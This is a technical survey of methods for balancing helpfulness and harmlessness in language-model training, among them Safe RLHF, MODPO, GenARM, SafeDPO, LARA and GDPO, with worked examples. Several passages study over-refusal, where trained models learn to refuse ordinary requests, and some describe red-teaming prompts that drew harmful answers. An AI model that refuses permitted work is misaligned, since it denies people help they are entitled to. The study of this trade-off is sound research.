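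Suppose that $w = 0.5$ and that annotators found the full answer more helpful than the refusal. The full answer's safety score is 0.9 lower, so the margin is −0.9. At the start of training, the policy equals the starting model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.34. The loss would be 0.69 if the two responses were equally safe, and 1.24 if the more helpful one were safer by 0.9. Training therefore pushes the policy hardest towards responses that are both more helpful and safer, and only weakly towards helpful responses that are less safe.

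Zhou and colleagues trained MODPO on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. When they simulated the human feedback with known reward models, MODPO's front was at least as good as the one from the reinforcement learning weight sweep. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness and reinforcement learning slightly better on harmlessness, which they suggest is because models trained with reinforcement learning easily learn to refuse. When they used real human comparisons, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, MODPO had the better front. Each MODPO model took 4.0 GPU hours to train on the safety task, less than a third of the time for reinforcement learning.

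MODPO also beat a simpler method that trains on both sets of comparisons at once and weights their losses, much as Anthropic did with its 2022 reward models. But MODPO is designed to reach the same optimum as a weighted sum, so it can't make the partial answer the best choice either.

Gupta and colleagues also warn that DPO tends to overfit when it learns only from a fixed set of responses. Their method samples new responses throughout training.

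### One policy with an adjustable balance

Gupta and colleagues train a single policy whose prompt begins with the desired balance, in a line such as "Helpfulness: 0.7, Harmlessness: 0.3". Each training step draws a random pair of weights, adds them to the prompt and samples two responses. Separate reward models, which are not given the weights, score both responses. The response with the higher weighted sum of scores counts as preferred, and the DPO loss is used to train the policy on the pair. Over many steps, the policy learns to adjust its responses to the weights in the prompt.

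With two objectives, this policy received as much training in total as the two specialists needed for averaging, and it takes no more compute to run than an ordinary model. The tests used small versions of Google's PaLM 2 at 11 balances between helpfulness and harmlessness. The policy's Pareto front dominated those of all the other methods except one, which averaged specialists trained with the same online version of DPO. Those specialists scored higher at the two extremes, but the single policy offered better compromises between them. The main comparison used the same reward models as the training, which probably inflates the scores of all the methods. A separate language model used as a judge also preferred the single policy's responses to those of each rival.

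Researchers can also describe the desired balance to the policy as target scores or as a direction. SteerLM, an earlier method, uses target scores. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* that users may then request impossible combinations, such as a very helpful summary of *Romeo and Juliet* in very few words. They use a direction instead, so 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity means "more helpful and less wordy" rather than a particular score for each. They tested only those two attributes, so their results don't show how well this works for harmlessness.

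Adjustable weights create a safety problem when one of them controls harmlessness rather than, say, verbosity. Whoever writes the weights in the prompt can set harmlessness to zero, so a developer would need to fix that weight or restrict its range before offering the model to the public.

### Guidance during generation

The remaining approach leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts its choices as it writes. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, train a special reward model for each objective. An ordinary reward model scores only complete responses, but theirs gives a probability for each possible next token, as a language model does. The system multiplies these probabilities together:

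$$\pi(y_t) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t)\;\cdot\;\pi_{\mathrm{help}}(y_t)^{a}\;\cdot\;\pi_{\mathrm{harmless}}(y_t)^{b}$$

Here $y_t$ is the next token, each probability depends on the prompt and the text so far, and the exponents $a$ and $b$ set the balance. Suppose the base model begins its reply with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Sorry" 40% of the time. The helpfulness model gives these words 80% and 20%, and the harmlessness model gives them 10% and 90%. With both exponents at 0.5, the two words become equally likely. Raising $b$ to 1 makes "Sorry" three times as likely as "Sure".

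This is the formula for the best penalised policy applied one token at a time. It is an approximation because the system rescales the probabilities at every token instead of once for the whole response.

Xu and colleagues compared methods on 500 prompts, starting from a 7-billion-parameter model and using GPT-4 as the judge. Guidance gave a better Pareto front than averaging specialists and did about as well as a weight sweep. The same small reward models could also guide a 65-billion-parameter model, which the researchers didn't have the resources to train. The exponents had to be set carefully because, as with the weights in a sum, equal values don't mean equal influence. The researchers let the harmlessness exponent go up to 5 and the helpfulness exponent only up to 1.

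Guidance adds computation to every response, and each further objective adds another model to run. With a single reward model as large as the language model, generating 128 tokens took 7.3 seconds, compared with 130.5 seconds for an earlier method that writes out part of a continuation for each candidate token before scoring it. *Merge and Guide* (2025) combines guidance with the averaging of specialised models.

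Xu and colleagues also give an example of a response that choosing between two policies by coin toss would never produce. A user asks how to post a tweet that looks as if it came from the president. The model trained for helpfulness explains how to fake one, and the model trained for harmlessness only discourages the idea. The guided model advises against impersonation, then suggests quoting the president's real tweets or using a parody account.

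## Treating harmlessness as a limit instead of a weight

Developers may be able to decide how much harm is too much even if they can't decide how many points of helpfulness one point of safety is worth. In constrained training, they set a limit on harm and the algorithm calculates the weight. Safe RLHF is the standard example, and Dai and colleagues built their separate reward and cost models for it. Most later methods modify Safe RLHF.

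### From a limit to a multiplier

Dai and colleagues begin with a strict aim. The policy should be as helpful as possible, and every response it might write should have a cost of zero or less, which puts it on the safe side of the line. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible response, so they replace this with an aim about averages:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le \tau$$

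Here $R$ is the helpfulness score, $C$ is the cost, and $\tau$ is the limit. Both averages cover the training prompts and the policy's own responses. The researchers set $\tau$ to 0 in the first of three training rounds and to −3 in the other two. The lower limit leaves a margin, because a policy with an average cost of zero could still write many unsafe responses.

PPO can't handle a limit directly. The Lagrangian method, a standard technique for optimising under constraints, turns the limit into a penalty of adjustable size:

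$$\max_{\theta}\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] - \tau\Big)$$

$\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. When the policy is over the limit, the bracket is positive, so minimising the expression raises $\lambda$, and the penalty grows until the policy's cost comes down. When the policy is under the limit, the bracket is negative and $\lambda$ falls, which gives helpfulness more influence. Training settles when the average cost is at the limit, or when $\lambda$ has fallen almost to zero because the most helpful policy was already within the limit.

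In practice, the algorithm alternates between two updates. PPO first trains the policy on its helpfulness advantage minus $\lambda$ times its cost advantage, with the total divided by $1+\lambda$ so that a large multiplier doesn't cause larger steps. The algorithm then changes the multiplier according to

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,\big(\bar{C}_k - \tau\big)$$

where $\bar{C}_k$ is a moving average of recent costs and $\alpha$ sets the speed. Updating the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive.

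Suppose that training uses the settings from the third round of Safe RLHF, with a limit of −3, a starting multiplier of 1 and $\alpha = 0.04$. The average costs in this table are invented:

| Update | Average cost | Amount over the limit | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | New share of weight on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.38 | 58% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.38 | 1.72 | 63% |
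| 3 | −5 | −2 | 1.72 | 1.50 | 60% |

In the first update, $\ln \lambda$ starts at 0 and rises by $0.04 \times 1 \times 8 = 0.32$, so the multiplier becomes $e^{0.32}$, or 1.38. The policy is still over the limit at the second update, so the multiplier rises again. By the third, the average cost is 2 below the limit, and the multiplier starts to fall. If the cost drifts back above −3, the multiplier will rise again.

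The multiplier changes more slowly when it is small. At $\lambda = 0.1$, exceeding the limit by 8 would raise it by only 3%, compared with 38% in the first update above. A policy that becomes unsafe after a long safe period could therefore stay over the limit for a while.

### How the multiplier differs from a weight

Once the multiplier stops moving, training maximises $R - \lambda C$, which is a weighted sum with a weight of $w = 1/(1+\lambda)$ on helpfulness. A developer who knew the final value of $\lambda$ could use it as a fixed weight from the start and aim for the same optimum. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, describe the multiplier as a shadow price, a term from economics. Here it is the average helpfulness the policy would gain if the limit were one unit looser.

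The advantage of a constraint is therefore practical. The algorithm searches for the weight within one training run and can change it as the policy changes, whereas a developer setting it by hand might need several runs. The limit also keeps its meaning if the helpfulness scores change scale. If all of them doubled, a harmlessness weight set by hand would be too low, but the multiplier would settle at roughly twice its previous value.

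Developers have to set the limit in the cost model's units. Zero has a clear meaning because annotators' safety labels define it, but it is hard to say what an average cost of −3 means for users. In that respect, a limit may be no easier to choose than a weight.

### The Safe RLHF experiments

Dai and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's first LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions and responses. They chose it partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts. In each of three rounds, they sampled responses from the latest model, had annotators label them, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the policy. Before the second and third rounds, they wrote prompts meant to elicit harmful responses and added the ones that worked. The first-round model, for example, refused to name an ideal murder weapon but then discussed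 knives and guns.

Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% for the third-round model. Human judges and GPT-4 also compared the models' responses in pairs, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a larger gap means that the higher-rated side wins more often. These are the gains from Alpaca-7B to the third-round model:

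| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +244.91 | +268.31 |
| People | +363.86 | +237.98 |

The model clearly improved on both measures. But these figures reflect the whole procedure, including three rounds of new labels and red-teaming, so they don't show how much the constraint contributed. Two further comparisons come closer to showing its contribution.

In the first experiment, the researchers replaced the multiplier with a fixed weight $\nu$ and trained on $R - \nu C$, using values of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Training with the two lowest or three highest weights improved one objective but worsened the other. The policies trained with weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced, but Safe RLHF still had better win rates against Alpaca-7B.

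This is a little surprising, since some fixed weight should lead to the same optimum as the constraint. One explanation is that none of the seven weights was close enough to that value. They put 99%, 67%, 50%, 33%, 17%, 9% and 1% of the total weight on helpfulness. In the earlier example, moving this share from 40% to 60% covered more than half the range of helpfulness, and only the 50% setting falls within that interval. The sensitive interval may be elsewhere for real reward models, but weights spaced this widely could easily miss it.

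Adjusting the weight during training may also help in itself. Training runs stop before reaching the theoretical optimum, and the best weight when half the responses are harmful may not be the best later. A finer sweep of fixed weights that included the multiplier's final value would have helped separate these explanations.

For the second comparison, annotators gave a single overall preference for each pair of first-round responses, and the researchers used these preferences to train a policy with ordinary PPO. This policy became notably more helpful than Alpaca-7B, but its harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF. The result supports Safe RLHF as a whole, but the two policies differed in their labels, the number of reward models and whether there was a constraint, so it doesn't show which of these mattered. The overall preferences may also have led to a different trade-off on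 much the same Pareto front.

GPT-4 judged both comparisons. Its instructions for judging harmlessness also included giving higher scores to responses that followed the user's instructions and expecting more helpful information from responses that were already safe. A policy that balanced the two aims would therefore have had some advantage over one that mostly refused, even on the harmlessness score.

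The researchers also wrote or selected the evaluation prompts themselves, including a tenth of the prompts from each round of red-teaming. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, object to measuring helpfulness on the same red-teaming prompts as safety, because judges tend to rate safe responses as helpful. In their early tests, GPT-4 rated the second-round Safe RLHF model as more helpful than they thought it was.

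### When the average hides unsafe responses

The main objection to Safe RLHF is that a limit on average cost doesn't restrict how harm is spread across responses. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero, but the second response is unsafe.

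A limit on average cost can have perverse results, as the earlier request for a former colleague's email address shows. If the cost is one minus the safety score, the refusal has a cost of 0, the partial answer 0.5 and the full answer 0.9. With a limit of 0.45, a policy that refuses half the time and answers in full the other half meets the limit exactly, while a policy that always gives the partial answer exceeds it, even though the partial answer is not nearly as harmful as the full one.

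Low-cost responses to ordinary requests can offset high-cost responses to risky ones in the average. If 80% of the training prompts are about grammar and their responses have an average cost of −5, while the other 20% are risky and their responses have an average cost of 10, the overall average is −2. Adding more grammar prompts would lower it further without making any risky response safer.

Peng and colleagues tested this with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training with a limit on average cost did not make the model safer, but training that penalised each unsafe response made unsafe responses less frequent.

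#### Greater confidence in the average

A related problem is that developers can only estimate a policy's average cost from a sample, so a policy may look safe by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF. The method trains a policy on one set of prompts, using a deliberately pessimistic limit on the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. It then tests the policy on separate prompts and calculates an upper bound on the true average cost. If that bound is over the limit, HC-RLHF returns "No Solution Found" instead of a policy.

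Suppose the limit is zero, developers accept a 10% risk of error, and 1,000 test responses have an average cost of −0.3 with a standard deviation of 5. The upper bound is about 0.2 above the measured average, or −0.1, which is below the limit, so the policy passes. If the measured average were −0.1, the bound would be about 0.1 and the policy would fail.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and the same 10% risk, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that broke the limit. Every candidate passed the safety test, though, so the trials didn't show whether the test would catch an unsafe one. The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter model once for each of five limits from 0 to −12. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's response more helpful in 55% of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 30%.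 It rated HC-RLHF's response more harmless in 46% and Safe RLHF's in 29%.

The guarantee covers only the average, so very safe responses can still offset unsafe ones. It also depends on users sending the same kinds of prompts as in the test, which Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge may not happen when people rephrase requests to avoid detection. They trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without Dai and colleagues' safe and unsafe labels. A cost of zero therefore doesn't mark where annotators separated safe responses from unsafe ones, and a policy can meet the limit without being safe by the annotators' standards.

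#### Limits on the whole range of costs

Some of the same researchers later developed RAD, a method that considers more than the average cost (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*). RAD compares the new policy's costs with the starting model's at every rank, from the safest responses to the most harmful. If the new policy's cost is no higher at any rank, its distribution is at least as safe, a relationship statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance.

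RAD doesn't require this outright. Write $Q(q)$ for the cost at rank $q$, where $q$ runs from 0 for the safest response to 1 for the most harmful. The constraint is

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\!\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - Q_{\theta}(q),\; 0\big)\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

where $w(q)$ determines how much each rank counts and $\kappa$ is the required improvement, set to 10 in the experiments. The formula adds up the ranks at which the new policy is safer and ignores those at which it is worse. Suppose that four responses from the starting model cost −3, 0, 3 and 6, and four from the new policy cost −19, −16, −13 and 8. The first three gaps are 16 and the last counts as zero, so with equal weights the average is 12. The new policy meets the constraint although its worst response has become more harmful, which is compensation again.

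Chittepu and colleagues note that the constraint alone doesn't establish dominance, and they say the ignored gaps typically shrink towards zero by the end of training. Developers can also put more weight on the harmful end. If only the worst quarter counted, the policy in the example would score zero and fail.

The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model. The table compares four of the seven versions of RAD with Safe RLHF. The second column gives the share of responses that the training cost model scored as safe. The last two columns show how often GPT-4o-mini rated each version less harmful and more harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

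| Method | Safe responses | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, all ranks equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, one rank only | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, worst responses only | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, weight rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Looking at the whole distribution didn't help when every rank counted equally. The versions that emphasised the worst responses did better, although the HarmBench results varied by several points between training runs. The version that counted only the worst responses was less helpful than Safe RLHF, while the exponential version was about as helpful. This is modest evidence that a constraint should concentrate on the most harmful responses.

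#### A penalty for each unsafe response

Peng and colleagues answer the objection most directly. They replace the cost with its positive part, so that a safe response counts as zero however safe it is:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C(x,y),\,0)\big]$$

The second average can be zero only if practically every response is safe, so this restores the strict aim that Dai and colleagues had relaxed. During training, the algorithm splits each batch into safe and unsafe responses. It trains on helpfulness alone for the safe ones and on helpfulness minus the cost penalty for the unsafe ones.

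This can change which response ranks first. Suppose that a cost of up to 0.5 counts as safe in the email example. The refusal and the partial answer then have no penalty and score 0.1 and 0.5. The full answer exceeds the limit by 0.4 and scores $0.9 - 0.4\lambda$, so the partial answer ranks first once $\lambda$ is above 1. An average limit can't produce this ranking, because it leads to a weighted sum.

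In the strict version, the penalty term is never negative, so the usual update can raise $\lambda$ but never lower it. Mistakes by the cost model also matter more, because a strict penalty would push the policy away from any useful response wrongly marked unsafe. In the later rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost model misclassified about 15% of responses.

*Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) takes a position between the two. Its authors point out that a model can look safe on average but remain relatively unsafe in a few categories of harm, so they give each category its own safety margin and adjust the margins during training. This prevents good results in one category, such as insults, from hiding bad results in another, such as weapons, but responses within a category can still offset each other.

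### Simpler ways to enforce a limit

Safe RLHF has to run a policy, a reward model, a cost model and the networks that estimate expected scores while the multiplier changes. Several researchers have tried to get the same result with a simpler setup.

#### Reordering the comparisons

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, return to the strict aim of making every response safe, but without reinforcement learning. They modify the comparisons and then train on them with DPO, using no reward model, cost model or multiplier. As *BSO* (2026) describes it, if annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, SafeDPO swaps the two so that the safe response is the preferred one. It also adds a margin to the loss for pairs with one safe and one unsafe response.

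In the email example, annotators might find the full answer more helpful than the refusal but label it unsafe. SafeDPO would then swap the pair so that the refusal is preferred. If annotators labelled the partial answer safe, it would still rank above the refusal, and the policy would learn to prefer it to both alternatives. If they labelled it unsafe, the policy would learn to refuse. The result depends heavily on how much risk annotators accept before labelling an answer unsafe, since a yes-or-no label can't distinguish a slight risk from a serious one.

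On a benchmark derived from the Safe RLHF data, Kim and colleagues report much better safety with competitive helpfulness, and the method worked on models with up to 13 billion parameters. In their conference slides, they report safety close to 100% but say it comes "at the cost of conservativeness". One would expect this tradeoff from a rule under which no amount of helpfulness can make up for an unsafe label.

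#### One objective at a time

Wachi and colleagues' method, SACPO, trains for helpfulness first and then for safety. It relies on a property of the formula for the best penalised policy. With a safety score $g$, the optimum under a limit on average harm is

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{help}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda^{*}}{\beta}\, g(x,y)\right)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{help}}$ is the best policy for helpfulness alone and $\lambda^{*}$ is the correct multiplier. Developers can therefore take a model already trained for helpfulness, treat it as the new starting point, and train it for safety with a KL coefficient of $\beta/\lambda^{*}$.

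Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda^{*} = 1$, and the starting model is equally likely to refuse or answer in full. Helpfulness training multiplies the odds of a full answer by $e^{8}$, because a full answer scores 0.8 higher on helpfulness than a refusal. Safety training multiplies them by $e^{-9}$, because a full answer scores 0.9 lower on safety. The final odds of a full answer are $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37 to 1, whichever step comes first.

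Each step can use its own data and algorithm, and the two datasets don't need to share prompts. But the theory doesn't give the value of $\lambda^{*}$. Wachi and colleagues avoid updating it during training because measurements of a language model's safety are noisy and repeated training is slow. They instead try a range of values for $\beta/\lambda$, which is another sweep over weights. To reduce the computation, they also train one very cautious model and average its parameters with those of the helpful model in different proportions, as in rewarded soups.

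The experiments started from Alpaca-7B, and GPT-4 judged helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 red-teaming prompts. Training with DPO for helpfulness and then for safety outperformed the Safe RLHF models on both, including those from later rounds that had learned from more data. The order of training mattered more than the theory predicts, especially at the most extreme setting, probably because real training doesn't reach the exact optimum at each step. The choice of algorithm also mattered, as a method that learns from separate good and bad examples worked well for helpfulness but much worse for safety.

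*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) keeps the adjustable multiplier but replaces PPO with DPO, retraining the policy each time the multiplier changes. The paper reports significantly higher rewards than a Safe RLHF approach under the same safety limit.

#### Solving for the multiplier first

Chittepu and colleagues' method, LARA, finds the multiplier $\lambda$ before changing the policy. It samples responses from the starting model, calculates how a given multiplier would change each one's probability, and estimates the resulting average cost. Raising $\lambda$ never increases the average cost of the best penalised policy, so a search over this single number finds the multiplier that meets the limit.

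Return to the email example with a limit of 0.45, a KL coefficient of 0.1, and a starting model that gives each of the three responses equally often. Searching between 0 and 1 by halving the interval gives:

| Multiplier tried | Average cost | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.83 | Raise it |
| 0.750 | 0.66 | Raise it |
| 0.875 | 0.48 | Raise it |
| 0.938 | 0.39 | Lower it |
| 0.906 | 0.44 | Lower it slightly |

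The estimated multiplier $\lambda$ is about 0.90. Developers could use this as the weight in ordinary RLHF, but the trained policy might violate the limit if it fell short of the optimum. Chittepu and colleagues instead leave the language model unchanged, sample several responses, and return the one with the highest $R - \lambda C$. The estimate depends on the starting model sometimes producing good responses and on the search prompts resembling those users will send.

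They tested the method on two 3-billion-parameter models. Multipliers below the calculated value broke the limit, and higher ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. With the reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project as judges, choosing among samples with LARA gave more helpful responses than SafeDPO and was competitive on harmlessness. Safe RLHF had the best overall trade-off, both with these judges and with GPT-4o-mini. Its advantage over SafeDPO suggests that the simpler methods haven't made it obsolete, at least for models of this size.

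GPT-4o-mini's scores for the sampled responses barely changed whether the multiplier was 0, 0.6 or 2. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge. Its helpfulness and harmlessness scores had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models, so it may have been judging general quality both times. The larger multipliers may also have lowered the cost model's scores without making the responses noticeably safer.

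## Keeping rewards separate inside the policy update

The reward formulas described earlier combine a response's helpfulness and safety scores into one number, and GRPO computes the response's advantage from that number. An algorithm can instead compute a separate advantage, or even a separate gradient, for each reward and then combine them. Researchers proposed several such methods in 2025 and 2026, mainly to stop one reward from dominating the other or the two from cancelling each other out.

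### What GRPO loses by adding first

In the NVIDIA paper *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show that when the reward is a sum, GRPO discards information by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Their example has two responses to a prompt and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. The last column gives the result of their method, GDPO, before its final rescaling.

| Total rewards | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
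|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

(The standard deviation here divides by one less than the number of responses. Dividing by two would give GRPO advantages of −1 and +1.)

Under GRPO, the better response gets the same advantage whether it wins on one reward or on both. GDPO avoids this by normalising each reward before adding. If $r_k^{(j)}$ is reward $k$ for response $j$, then

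$$A_k^{(j)} = \frac{r_k^{(j)} - \operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}, \qquad A^{(j)} = \sum_k w_k A_k^{(j)}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(j)} = \frac{A^{(j)} - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon}$$

The first mean and standard deviation are calculated over the responses to one prompt, $w_k$ is the weight on reward $k$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The last formula rescales the totals across the whole training batch so advantages don't grow as developers add rewards. Without this step, training occasionally failed to converge.

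A simpler fix is to leave out GRPO's division, as some recent systems do. The first two rows of the table would then give ±0.5 and ±1. Liu, Dong and colleagues tried this when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the required format. Averaged over five runs, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
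| Starting model | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The format reward ran from 0 to 1 and the correctness reward from −3 to 3, so format made up a small part of the sum. Without the division, that part was probably too small to learn from. GDPO gives both rewards a similar spread, which effectively gives format more weight. Some of its advantage over GRPO may therefore come from a better balance between the rewards rather than from the finer distinctions in the first table.

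### Separate normalisation with reward model scores

Reward models give continuous scores, which almost never tie, so exact collapse is rare in helpfulness and safety training. But GRPO still divides by the spread of the sum, which can be tiny when the two scores pull in opposite directions. This happens with the three responses to the request for a former colleague's email address. (The standard deviations here divide by three, as in the earlier calculation.)

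| Response | Helpfulness advantage | Safety advantage | GDPO total | GRPO on the equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −1.22 | +1.27 | +0.04 | +1.41 |
| Partial answer | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| Full answer | +1.22 | −1.18 | +0.05 | −0.71 |

GRPO pushes strongly towards refusing, as described earlier, even though the refusal's summed reward is only slightly higher than the others. GDPO's totals stay close to zero, so after the batch rescaling they have little effect compared with totals from prompts where one response is clearly best. This seems to reflect the scores better, since the three responses are nearly tied at equal weights.

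GDPO still ranks the partial answer last. For any one prompt, it amounts to a weighted sum of the rewards with weights $w_k/\operatorname{std}(r_k)$, and no weighted sum of these scores ranks the partial answer first.

Dividing each reward by its own spread also enlarges meaningless differences. Suppose a user asks for a grammar correction and the policy writes four replies. Their helpfulness scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and their safety scores are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. The safety differences are negligible, and GRPO on the sum would reinforce the best correction. Under GDPO, the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. This example is contrived, but a milder version could occur whenever a safety model's scores for harmless replies are slightly noisy.

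### When one reward is easier than the other

Changing the reward weights may not give developers the priorities they want. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained models on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Writing less is easier than solving harder problems, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both GRPO and GDPO reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 of the 500 steps, while correctness fell. GDPO's correctness then recovered and kept improving, but GRPO's began to decline again after about 400 steps.

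Using a 7-billion-parameter model, they next kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight. Length weights of 0.75 and 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong answers. On AIME, a test of hard competition problems, the share clearly rose only when the weight was 0.25. The weight had to be much smaller than the intended priorities would suggest before it had a clear effect.

Their remedy is a conditional reward, which pays out only when another reward reaches a threshold $t$. They multiply the easier reward by a switch, which is 1 if the harder reward is at least $t$ and 0 if it is lower. In the mathematics training, a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. These are the AIME results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

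| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The conditional reward raised accuracy with both algorithms, and the gain was larger than that from switching from GRPO to GDPO under the ordinary reward. It also made the effect of the weights more predictable, since lowering the length weight now steadily increased the share of long answers. On programming problems, GDPO with two rewards had a test-case pass rate up to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's. When the researchers added a third reward for code that runs without errors, pass rates were about equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its answers exceeded the limit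 less often.

GDPO's own experiments did not cover helpfulness and harmlessness, and it isn't obvious how to carry the remedy over. In mathematics, correctness is both the harder objective and the more important one, so it makes sense to put it first. Safety is often the more important objective on a dangerous request, but it is also the easier one, because a policy can earn a high safety score by refusing. Conditions with a threshold of 0.3 would give the three responses these totals:

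| Response | No condition | Helpfulness counts only if safe | Safety counts only if helpful | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | **1.1** | **1.1** | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Partial answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | **1.0** | **1.0** |
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0.1 | **1.0** | 0.1 |

Protecting the more important objective, as Meta did with Llama 2, rules out the full answer but leaves refusal with the highest score. Making the easy reward depend on the hard one removes the incentive to refuse but lets the full answer tie for the highest score. With both conditions, the partial answer scores highest, much as it does when the scores are multiplied. However, a policy would then earn almost nothing for refusing a request it should refuse, unless the helpfulness model rewarded well-explained refusals.

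### Responses with mixed results

If one of two responses is only helpful and the other is only harmless, their reward pairs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both totals are 1, so GRPO gives both responses an advantage of zero. GDPO does too, because each response gets +0.71 on one reward and −0.71 on the other. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages also cancel when three responses earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, although Liu, Dong and colleagues suggest that GDPO preserves the difference in this case.

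Unequal weights break the tie, and here the two algorithms differ. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.6 and harmlessness 0.4, GRPO gives the helpful response +0.71, the same as if it had won on both. GDPO gives it +0.14, a fifth as much, so a slight preference for helpfulness has only a slight effect on the update.

GD²PO, which a team at Alibaba released in June 2026, treats mixed results as a reason to ignore a response. Liu, Liu and colleagues compute GDPO's separate advantages and then apply one of two filters. The hard filter discards any response whose advantages have opposite signs, counting zero as neutral. The softer filter measures how much of the signal survives addition:

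$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\left|\sum_k w_k A_k\right|}{\sum_k \left|w_k A_k\right|}$$

The name stands for signal-to-noise ratio. The ratio is 1 when all the advantages agree and 0 when they cancel. A response with advantages of +1.2 and −0.2 has a ratio of 0.71. The hard filter would discard this response. The soft filter would also discard it at a threshold of 0.8, which the researchers used for helpfulness and safety, but would keep it at a threshold of 0.5.

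GD²PO also multiplies each prompt's update by the share of its responses that are kept. If only one response of four is kept, that response counts for a quarter of what it otherwise would. The researchers reason that a prompt with few consistent responses gives less reliable evidence about which way to move the policy.

#### Does the filter discard the cases that matter most?

In the email address example, the hard filter discards the refusal and the full answer because each is good on one score and bad on the other. It keeps the partial answer only because that answer's helpfulness is exactly average, and the slightly negative advantage makes the model a little less likely to produce it. If the partial answer's helpfulness score were a little higher, the filter would discard it too, and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

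The hard filter also prevents developers from using weights to decide these cases. Suppose they give safety three times the weight of helpfulness. For a response with advantages of +1.2 for helpfulness and −1.2 for safety, GDPO's total is 1.2 − 3.6 = −2.4, so training strongly discourages it. The hard filter discards the response because the signs differ, whatever the weights. The remaining responses have two advantages with the same sign, so the weights affect how far the policy moves but never whether a response becomes more or less likely. The soft filter does use the weights, but it would also discard this response because the ratio is only 0.5.

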